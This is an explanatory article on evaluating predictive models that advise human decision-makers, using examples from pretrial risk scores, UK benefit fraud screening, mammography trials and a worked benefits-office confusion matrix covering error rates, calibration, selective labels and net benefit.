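# Evaluating predictive models that advise a human decision-maker

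## A model that advises and a person who decides

In decision support, a model's output goes to a person who makes the final decision. The model is usually statistical and uses records of past cases to estimate how likely something is to be true of a new case, for example that a defendant will fail to appear in court, that a patient has sepsis, or that a benefit claim contains an error. The person who decides is the reviewer, who may be a judge, a doctor or a caseworker. In full automation, the output triggers the action and no person decides the case.

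Decision support is already common in courts, hospitals and welfare agencies. Over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk scores to inform judges' decisions about pretrial release, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, its staff should check. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Whether they do so in practice depends on how the department has arranged their work.

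Under both full automation and decision support, the model turns the recorded facts about a case into a score, and the system may flag every case that scores above some threshold. Full automation then applies a fixed rule to the score to make the decision. With decision support, the decision also depends on the reviewer, who may know things that are missing from the model's data and may give the score a lot of weight or none. The model's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how accurate the reviewer's decisions will be.

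### Where the person stands

The simplest design shows the decision-maker a score along with the case file. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment that ran from 2017 to 2019 in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected cases. The judge set bail whether or not the score was shown, and the score had no effect unless the judge acted on it.

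When a model's recommendation is the default, disagreeing with it takes more work than agreeing. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to release every low- or moderate-risk defendant on a non-financial bond unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override, and Kentucky judges had to justify only their overrides.

In medicine the model often works as a second reader. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a model can take over part of that work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, the model helped radiologists detect cancers and determined how many radiologists read each scan (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Scans with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist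 and scans with a 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Designers also have to choose whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution, according to *Humanwashing* (2026). A radiologist who writes down an opinion first can compare the output with it.

A filter determines which cases a person sees. DWP has run one since May 2022 on requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. The model gives each request a probability of fraud or error. DWP sends requests above the threshold to a caseworker and withholds the money until the caseworker responds. The caseworker does not see the score or know that a model made the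 referral. DWP also mixes in control cases to guard against reviewer bias.

DWP's fairness assessment of this system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and says that the model does no automated decision-making. Yet DWP automatically approves requests that none of its fraud controls has marked as high risk. Approval is a decision too, and the department loses money when it is wrong. Perhaps nobody counts it as a decision because it is the answer the claimant wants. By the definitions above, the system is decision support for the flagged requests and full automation for the others.

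Deferral also divides the cases, but by uncertainty, with the system deciding the clear ones and handing the doubtful ones to a person. The simplest version uses the model's own confidence to choose which cases to hand over. Liu and colleagues report that a method called learning to defer can do better, because it trains the model together with the rule for handing over and considers how well the person is likely to do. Handing over a case helps little if the person is likely to do even worse than the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the experts' capacity as limited, so the penalty for handing over one more case depends on the state of the system.

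Writers on oversight often sort such designs by the person's distance from a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) uses a finer scale, running from low, medium and high decision support through approval and veto to full automation.

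The line between advice and full automation is hard to draw when a person has a veto. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a workable test. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it. If a supervisor could have stopped a payment but never opened the file, no person decided that case, so it belongs with full automation, whatever the supervisor's formal role.

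### Why institutions keep a person in charge

Liu and colleagues sort the possible designs by whether a person must keep control of the final decision and whether that person is likely to have information that the model was not trained on. These two criteria give four situations, each with its own task for the designer.

| | A person need not decide | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Same information** | Automate | Persuade the reviewer to accept the model's advice as often as possible |
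| **Different information** | Divide the cases between model and person | Show the reviewer how well the model and the reviewer are each likely to do |

The top row draws on research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, showing that statistical models on average match or beat human experts given the same information. If that holds in a given office, a reviewer with no additional information will tend to make decisions less accurate by overriding the model. The institution may still have good reasons to want that reviewer, such as liability or accountability, and Liu and colleagues give medical treatment as an example. But frequent overrides there would be a warning sign rather than evidence of healthy oversight.

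In the bottom row, the person is supposed to add knowledge, and some evidence suggests that people do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) concerns child welfare call workers who decided which reports to investigate while their tool sometimes displayed a miscalculated risk score. Among cases with similar displayed scores, the workers were far more likely to send forward those whose true score was higher, so they must have drawn on something else, either the call itself or the administrative records. When the displayed score was too high, however, they made a clear adjustment only in the highest risk band. Whether people add information needs to be tested in each setting, since the research on experts and models contradicts the common belief that people hold valuable private knowledge.

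Accountability and law explain the right-hand column. DWP pays a contractor to review existing Universal Credit claims, and the contractor's agents reviewed nearly 155,000 cases between September 2024 and March 2025. The National Audit Office notes that these agents have no authority to decide on behalf of the Secretary of State, so any case that involves a decision about entitlement goes back to DWP's own staff. This restriction applies to human reviewers, so it concerns who answers for the decision and can hardly be about the accuracy of machines. Appeals work in a similar way. According to the department's published record of the advances tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants can appeal against the caseworker's decision as they could against any other, and there is no separate process for the model.

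Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Doing so may not be enough to avoid the restriction. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* cites the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

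### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

An invented example shows how the basic measures work. A benefits office has 1,000 claims to screen, 100 of which contain a serious error. A model scores every claim and flags 170. Caseworkers review the flagged claims and decide what to do about each. The counts form a confusion matrix.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 90 | 170 |
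| **Not flagged** | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that the model flags, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of erroneous claims that it misses, which is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Of the 170 claims it flags, 80 are erroneous, or 47%. A caseworker who opens a flagged file is therefore slightly more likely to find a sound claim than an erroneous one. Although the model flags only one sound claim in ten, sound claims outnumber erroneous ones nine to one, so they make up more than half of the flags.

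Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 890 claims correctly, or 89%. A model that flagged nothing would score 90%.

Medical studies usually report the complements of the two error rates. Sensitivity is 100% minus the false negative rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, so the benefits model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% with the model and 73.8% under standard double reading, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The false negative rates were therefore 19.5% and 26.2%, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The figures with the model measure how radiologists performed when using it, not how the model performed alone.

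The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 10%, and it strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims contained an error and the model kept the same two error rates, it would flag 40 erroneous claims and 95 sound ones, and the share of flags that were correct would drop from 47% to about 30%. The base rate also gives a minimum standard for the model. An office that picked 170 claims at random would expect to find 17 errors, while the model finds 80, nearly five times as many. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as effective as a random control sample.

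Ranking ability is how well the scores place erroneous claims above sound ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen erroneous claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but both error rates do. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound claims.

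A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the claims that a calibrated model scores at 30%, about 30% turn out to contain an error. A model can rank claims well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make a well-calibrated model's probabilities too low. A model that gave every claim in the example a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them contain an error, but useless for choosing which files to open. Calibration matters most when the reviewer sees the score and treats it as the actual probability of an error.

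### Which errors review can reach

Suppose the caseworkers see only the 170 flagged claims and never make a mistake. They clear all 90 false flags and confirm all 80 errors, so the false positive rate falls from 10% to zero. The false negative rate stays at 20%, because the 20 missed errors are among the 830 claims that nobody reviewed. Real caseworkers will also clear some of the 80 errors by mistake, which raises the false negative rate above 20%. Review under a filter can therefore lower the false positive rate but not the false negative rate.

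The number of false positives that human review removes depends on both the reviewers and the model. Reviewers may accept a flag when other evidence should have led them to reject it, a tendency called automation bias. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on the false matches of commercial face recognition systems. Even untrained reviewers caught enough of them to reduce errors significantly, but they caught fewer at stricter security settings. Presumably the faces that a system still wrongly matches at a strict setting are also the ones that look most alike to people. Reviewers' success also varied between algorithms with comparable error rates, so an office cannot tell from a model's error rates how many of its errors staff will correct.

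Clearing a false flag also does not undo all of its effects. The National Audit Office points out that legitimate claimants referred by the advances model still have to find and supply extra evidence, and DWP put the median delay at one day.

Other arrangements let the person correct different errors. A judge who sees a score beside every file can correct scores that are too high or too low. Under deferral, the model's confident mistakes go uncorrected, whether they are false alarms or misses. An office that uses a filter must review some unflagged files to learn about its misses, and DWP picks some existing claims for review at random to check for new types of error. In the example, a random tenth of the unflagged claims would be 83 files containing about two errors. Repeating this over many batches would let the office estimate how many errors the model misses, though it would find few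 of them.

A model with a low error rate may thus fail to improve decisions. Liu and colleagues point out that even a tool that perfectly predicted what would help each person might change no outcomes if decision-makers ignored it. Evaluators of decision support therefore need to examine the model, the reviewer's response to it, how well the two perform together, and the decisions that result.

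## Fixing the decision, the outcome and the comparison before measuring

The model in the benefits office misses 20% of the erroneous claims and flags 10% of the sound ones. Whether those rates are good depends on what a caseworker can do about a flag, what the office counts as a serious error and how staff would choose files without the model. An evaluator who settles these questions after seeing the results can often find answers that make the model look good. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) draws on statistical decision theory to list the minimum a study should specify: the uncertain fact that determines the payoff, the process that produces signals about it, the available actions and a rule for scoring them. Decision support needs a longer list, because the model and the reviewer receive different signals and the action may change the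 outcome.

### Six choices to record

The evaluator starts by identifying the decision and listing its options. A caseworker with a flagged claim might pay it, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and a study that recorded only payments and refusals would miss the requests for evidence. The list should also include useful actions that nobody currently takes. For example, courts use risk scores to choose between release and detention, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced failures to appear.

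The predicted outcome needs an exact definition. "Serious error" could mean an overpayment above some amount or any claim a caseworker later corrected. The same flags would have different error rates under the two definitions.

The evaluator also has to specify the action under which the outcome would occur. An error in a benefit claim exists whether or not anyone reviews the claim. But a defendant can miss a court date only after being released, so the risk of non-appearance has to mean the risk if released. This condition is often hidden in medical data. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted a low risk of returning to hospital for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. The prediction was reasonable for patients who would get intensive care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide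 who could go without that care.

The next step is to fix the cost ratio, which is the harm from a missed case divided by the harm from a false positive. If the office acted on every flag and each false positive counted as one unit of harm, the model's errors would total 90 plus 20 times the ratio. Flagging nothing would total 100 times the ratio, and flagging everything would total 900. The model does less harm than both only if the ratio is between about 1.1 and 40.5. An office that considered a missed case no worse than a false positive would therefore do better to flag nothing than to use the model.

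Some consequences of a decision do not fit into the ratio. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for the problem that people care about things the predicted label does not fully reflect. A caseworker may decide not to suspend a payment because the family would be unable to pay rent. If the evaluation counts only errors found, that decision will look like a mistake.

The evaluator should then list the information that the reviewer has but the model lacks, such as the contents of a phone call. In Paul Meehl's standard example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice the broken leg when the statistical table omitted it. He insisted only that someone check how often such exceptions were right. An evaluator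 can do this by having reviewers record the reason for each override and comparing the reasons with what happened.

The last choice is what to compare the model with. Compared with random selection, the model's 80 correct flags are a gain of 63. If experienced caseworkers choosing 170 files themselves would find 60, the gain over present practice is 20. If a simple rule, such as opening every claim with a recent change of address, would find 75, the model adds five. A simple rule is worth including in the comparison because such rules often do well. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a linear model with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for US courts that had access to 137 inputs.

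Present practice is the same as the person deciding alone only where no model is in use yet. An office replacing an old model needs to compare the new system with both, and also with full automation to find out what the reviewer adds. The choice of comparison can change whether the reviewer appears to help. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) estimates the running costs of algorithmic college admissions in Denmark at 16.6 million dollars, of which 15.6 million comes from worse screening when people override the algorithm. These overrides are a cost compared with full automation, but the same mixed system might still be an improvement over admissions officers working without an algorithm.

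### Proxies and missing outcomes

The recorded outcome may be only a proxy for what matters. Courts want to predict who will commit a crime, but their data record who was arrested, and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes arrest a biased measure of crime. Wang and colleagues give a medical example, ImpactPro, which predicts healthcare costs to help decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the tool underestimates their need.

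A proxy also distorts the evaluation of the reviewer. A nurse who knows that a patient is very ill despite low past costs will override a low score. If the evaluator judges that decision by the patient's costs, the nurse will seem wrong and the model right. The benefits office would have the same problem if it recorded a claim as erroneous whenever the claimant failed to return a form. The model would partly learn to predict unreturned forms, and a caseworker who phoned the claimant and resolved the matter would seem to have missed an error.

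Even a good measure of the outcome may be missing for many cases. Outcomes observed only when a particular decision was made are called selective labels. A court learns whether released defendants return, but not whether detained defendants would have. A lender sees defaults only on the loans it made.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 60, and 12 of them (20%) miss their court date. If the judge had chosen whom to detain at random, 20% would be a fair estimate for all 100. More likely, the judge detained the 40 who seemed least reliable in court. Without further assumptions, the number who would have missed court if all 100 had been released could be anything from 12 to 52.

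The reviewer's private knowledge makes this problem hard. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring it leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data support only partial conclusions when reviewers have such knowledge, like the range of 12 to 52. A single figure requires two assumptions: that among cases with the same recorded facts the decision is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision. Full automation with a fixed threshold breaks the second assumption, because all cases on one side of the threshold get the same decision. Reviewers who disagree with one another at least leave some outcomes to learn from. A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem.

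### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

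In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone is treated, 70 patients in the slow group and 50 in the fast group survive six months. Under the new policy, the slow group still has 70 survivors, but the fast group goes untreated and has only 30. Twenty more patients die. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the groups, so an evaluator who looked only at the AUC would report an improvement.

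But a rising AUC is not always a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in the simple case of a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats according to a single yes-or-no feature.

| Before the model | Treated under the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | Patients with a poor forecast | Harm | Benefit |
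| Everyone treated | Patients with a poor forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The top row covers the most familiar use of risk scores. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, and the model looks less accurate. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. This effect makes the well-known failure of a sepsis model from Epic, a health software company, harder to interpret. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. Poor performance in new hospitals could explain the gap, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment can also lower the AUC, and it is impossible to tell from the AUC alone which explanation is right.

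Calibration after deployment can also mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients whose outcomes it does not affect. In the radiotherapy example, the model's 50% survival forecast for fast-growing tumours becomes wrong once survival falls to 30%, but it would also become wrong if a change in treatment raised survival. For outcomes that treatment can alter, stable calibration after launch may mean that doctors are ignoring the model. The result does not apply to predicting errors already present in a benefit claim, where a good model should stay calibrated.

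The proofs assume that clinicians follow the threshold exactly, but in practice they will follow it only some of the time. This makes the AUC even harder to interpret, because the change in AUC depends on which forecasts they acted on. Patient outcomes with and without the model are the better measure.

### High risk and likely benefit

The hospital in the radiotherapy example made another mistake, which would matter even if forecasts never fulfilled themselves. It predicted who would live longest, but it needed to know who would live longer because of the treatment. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student with a high predicted risk of dropping out. If the student is moving to another city, extra tutoring will do little, but it might do a lot for someone who is struggling with the coursework. Suppose tutoring cuts the first student's risk from 80% to 79% and the second's from 40%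 to 20%. A college that gives priority to the students at highest risk would tutor the first student before the second, even though tutoring helps the second far more.

Kleinberg and colleagues argued that this problem is often avoidable because many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a good forecast because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which is wasted on patients who die soon afterwards. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Wang and colleagues object that surviving a year does not show that a patient benefited, and that patients differ in how much risk they would accept for a working knee. They found no real problem in which the forecast alone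 determined the best action.

That seems too strong as a general rule. The benefits office is fairly close to the umbrella case, because the errors exist whether or not anyone looks for them, but the value of opening a file still depends on whether the office can correct the error and recover the money. Where the action is meant to change the outcome, the evaluator should ask for an estimate of the outcome under each option. *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* recommends this for public administration, partly because officials who disagree about values could still use the same predictions.

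### How a correct prediction can mislead a rational person

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated decision-maker who reasons perfectly to test whether a reviewer can avoid these traps by thinking carefully about what a prediction means. The right response to a prediction depends on what the decision-maker believes about the data behind it. Suppose a doctor learns from a model that a cancer patient will probably live for two months. A heavy dose might help if the model's training data came from patients who had little treatment, but palliative care may be kinder if those patients had the heaviest treatment available.

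In the simulation, the historical data cover 1,000 patients, each with a body weight, a chemotherapy dose and a survival time in months. The doses follow a protocol based on weight, with some variation. Survival is 12 months, minus 0.1 months per unit of weight, plus one month per unit of dose, plus a little noise. A linear regression trained on these data predicts survival from weight alone, so its forecast reflects whatever dose past patients usually received.

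The simulated doctor, or agent, knows what type of model it is using and how many patients the model was trained on, but cannot see the data. The agent sees a new patient's weight and predicted survival and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, including those about past doses and how well the treatment works. It then estimates how much longer the patient would live with 20 units than with 10, and gives 20 if the expected gain is more than five months. The true gain is ten months. Nyberg and colleagues ran each setting 50 times and compared the results with those of the same agent deciding without a prediction.

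When the agent was wrong only about how well the treatment works, the prediction moved the agent's estimate closer to the truth, and patients did better in the cases where the original belief would have led to the lower dose. When the agent was wrong about how past patients had been treated, the prediction could make outcomes worse than they would have been without the model.

For example, a patient of average weight, 80 units, would live four months without treatment. The model predicts 16 months, so the agent credits the other 12 to treatment. Past patients of this weight actually received about 12 units, which gives the correct figure of one month per unit. But if the agent is sure they received 30, it concludes that each unit adds only 0.4 months and that ten extra units would add four. Because this is below the five-month threshold, the agent gives the lower dose, and the patient lives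 ten months less than on the higher dose. Without the model, the agent would have kept its correct belief about the treatment and given the higher dose.

The harm therefore occurs when a false belief about past treatment moves the estimated benefit across the threshold for acting. Smaller mistakes distort the estimate but don't change the decision. False beliefs about other influences on survival could also do harm, but in this set-up only if they were extreme. When Nyberg and colleagues gave the agent a badly specified regression, even a moderately wrong belief about the patients' weights did harm. Adding more patient characteristics, up to 32, made almost no difference.

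Better calibration would not solve the problem. Nyberg and colleagues construct two worlds in which a model makes identical, perfectly calibrated predictions. The treatment raises the outcome by one unit in one world and lowers it by one unit in the other, but a difference in past treatment exactly offsets the difference in effect. An agent with the wrong belief about past treatment concludes from the prediction that it is in the harmful world and withholds a treatment that works. Telling the agent how past patients were treated is enough to correct the decision.

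This result is evidence about a mechanism, but it doesn't show how doctors behave, because the data are synthetic, the relationships are linear, and the agent sees one prediction and updates its beliefs perfectly, as no real person would. It is unknown whether clinicians draw such inferences from a risk score at all. Still, the agent went wrong despite reasoning perfectly, so training reviewers to reason better would not be enough. They need to know what treatment the people in the training data received. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, had already warned of causal blind spots in using prediction models for treatment decisions.

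Nyberg and colleagues suggest an audit before launch, which would involve asking prospective users what they believe about past treatment and its effects, simulating their decisions with and without the model, and correcting the beliefs that lead to harm. Full automation would remove the reviewer's beliefs from the decision, but whoever set the threshold would have to make the same assumptions.

### The case against predictive optimization

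Wang and colleagues think problems like these count against a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. From a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment. They checked each of the eight for seven flaws. Three were proxies, unrepresentative data and the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it. The other four were the limits of predicting social outcomes, unequal performance across groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision and people's incentive to game the inputs.

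They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. Some of the evidence is weak. For a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. They conclude that such systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, and should be considered illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

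The argument applies less directly to decision support. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person may use a score as one factor among several, and say their analysis applies more strongly the closer a system comes to their definition. A model that looks for errors already present in benefit claims falls partly outside that definition. But adding a human reviewer does not answer the critique. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two model scores they saw. That is reassuring about arbitrary modelling choices, but both scores could still have been predicting the wrong outcome.

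The main reply is that people deciding without a model have the same faults. Judges also learn only what released defendants do, and they hear about arrests rather than crimes. They can rank cases badly too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that judges in New York City jailed about 10% of defendants whose risk was close to zero, yet released nearly half of the defendants in some groups with a predicted risk as high as 80%. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide cut detentions by up to 40% with no increase in crime or missed court dates. *The use of algorithms in society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) attributes the general advantage of statistical prediction to bias and noise in human judgment.

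Recht cites a wider review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and statistical or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods were clearly more accurate in 46% of the comparisons and about equal in 48%, while clinicians did substantially better in under 6%. Recht also responds to critics of recidivism scores by describing one of the first. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted favourable facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, and the count predicted their behaviour about as well as, or better than, two prison psychiatrists did. Burgess hoped the score would make parole more liberal and less political.

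This reply refutes the idea that a proxy or a biased record is by itself a reason to prefer unaided judgment, but it does not show that the algorithm's decisions would do more good. Most of these comparisons measure success by the recorded outcome, so they inherit its faults, and Recht argues that judging by averages favours statistical rules almost by definition. The New York simulation also has the algorithm decide in place of the judges. Ludwig and colleagues assume a quarter of the benefit if judges only see the algorithm's advice, and they say that nobody can know how people will respond until the tool is in use.

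The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. But the alternatives they consider include published eligibility categories, partial lotteries and changes to the institution itself, as well as judges and caseworkers. Ludwig and colleagues want more research and careful evaluation before governments expand these tools. The remaining dispute is largely about who bears the burden of proof. In the case of benefits, it should be the agency, because it holds the records and can run the comparison. Claimants have neither the records nor the means to run it, and they have no other office to turn to.

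## Measuring the model on its own

Once the evaluator has settled the decision, the outcome and the comparison, they can run the model on past cases and check its scores against what happened. This test covers most of what determines the decisions of a fully automated system. In decision support, it shows what kind of information the reviewer will get, and some measures matter more because a person will read the output.

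*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 measures and recommends four for most studies: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the model's scores for cases with and without the condition. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

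### Ranking ability and error rates

ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so a surgeon can take a higher score as good evidence that one patient is at greater risk than another. But the AUC reflects only how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't show whether the scores are accurate as estimates of risk. Van Calster and colleagues reject the idea that a model becomes useful above a particular AUC, because the AUC doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

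At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX missed 20 of the 434 malignant tumours (5%) and flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones (36%). A reviewer sees the flag but doesn't know the outcome, so they need to know how often flagged and unflagged cases turn out to be positive. Of the women ADNEX flagged, 72% had cancer, compared with 6% of those it did not flag. In the benefits office, 47% of flags are correct and 98% of unflagged claims are sound.

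Van Calster and colleagues treat error rates as optional and warn against judging a model by overall accuracy. When they corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The corrected model caught more cancers but also flagged more benign tumours. That is better if a missed cancer is much worse than unnecessary surgery, but accuracy counts the two errors equally. They also advise against the F1 score, a popular measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, because it leaves out the patients without cancer whom the model correctly does not flag.

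Error rates should be given more weight in decision support, because they show the office how many false flags its caseworkers will have to catch and how many errors will never reach them. The plot of scores also shows how many cases fall close to the threshold, which error rates do not. ADNEX gave most benign tumours very low scores, while the scores for malignant tumours were more spread out.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

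The threshold should follow from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of containing a serious error, a false positive costs 1, and a missed error costs *R*, the cost ratio. Acting on the claim is a mistake only if the claim is sound, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of *pR*. Acting is cheaper when

*pR* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

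With a cost ratio of 2, the office should act on claims that have more than a one-in-three chance of containing an error. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40% for ADNEX, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. People who find a ratio hard to state can instead say how many unnecessary operations they would accept to treat one cancer properly, and an answer of nine corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

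Some analysts instead search the data for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly puts the best threshold at the base rate. In the benefits office that would be 10%, which treats a false negative as nine times as bad as a false positive, although nobody chose that ratio.

The harm from a mistake also depends on the action taken. Suspending a sound claim does far more harm than opening its file. If opening the file does a tenth as much harm, the ratio rises from 2 to 20 and the threshold falls from 33% to about 5%, provided the caseworker then decides correctly. An office with human review therefore needs a low threshold for sending a file to the caseworker and a higher one for the caseworker's decision to suspend the claim.

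### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. If *N* is the number of cases and *t* the threshold, then

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The last factor, 1/*R*, is the cost of a false positive relative to that of a missed case. Suppose the benefits model flags the 170 claims that score at least one third, and the office suspends payment on all of them. With a cost ratio of 2, the net benefit is 80/1,000 − 90/1,000 × 0.5 = 0.035. The model is worth as much as one that found 35 errors per 1,000 claims and flagged no sound claims. The net benefit is zero for flagging nothing and −0.35 for flagging everything.

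A decision curve repeats the calculation at every threshold a reasonable person might choose, recounting the flags each time, and plots the results beside those for flagging everything and flagging nothing. This is useful for decision support because reviewers often disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, and each can look up the result at the threshold that matches their view.

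A model that ranks patients well may still add little net benefit over treating everyone. ADNEX, with an AUC of 0.91, had a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold. The published counts imply about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery, so using the model added the equivalent of only 1.4 correctly treated cancers per 100 women. Treating everyone was hard to beat because cancer was common among these women and, at a 10% threshold, unnecessary surgery counts as a fairly small harm.

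Net benefit is calculated as if every flag leads to action, so it measures the model under full automation. If caseworkers cleared all 90 false flags and confirmed all 80 errors, the office's net benefit would rise from 0.035 to 0.08, before subtracting anything for their time.

### Checking calibration

The simplest check divides the number of cases with the condition by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its scores. If the benefits model's scores added up to 80 and 100 claims contained an error, the ratio would be 1.25, meaning the scores were too low on average. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23. The calibration intercept measures the same kind of shift on the log-odds scale. Zero is ideal, and a positive value, such as ADNEX's 0.81, means the scores are too low.

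Scores can be right on average but too extreme or too moderate. The calibration slope measures this. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the score, and its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, cases scored 90% have the condition only 75% of the time, and cases scored 10% have it 25% of the time. A reviewer who relied on these scores would be too sure in both directions. A slope below 1 can be a sign that the model fitted its training data too closely. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so the spread of its scores was about right.

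A calibration plot shows whether a model's scores match observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts the cases by score, divides them into perhaps ten groups, and plots the share with the condition in each group against the group's average score, or draws a smooth curve instead. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. ADNEX's curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, so its scores were generally too low. Single-number summaries are less informative. The expected calibration error, for example, averages the gaps between score and frequency, but it depends on how the evaluator divides the groups and does not show whether the scores are too high or too low.

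Measuring calibration also takes a lot of data. Early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 cases with the condition, so the benefits office, with 100 errors per batch, should combine several batches. The overall calibration plot can look good even when calibration is poor for some groups of claimants, so the office also needs to check each group separately.

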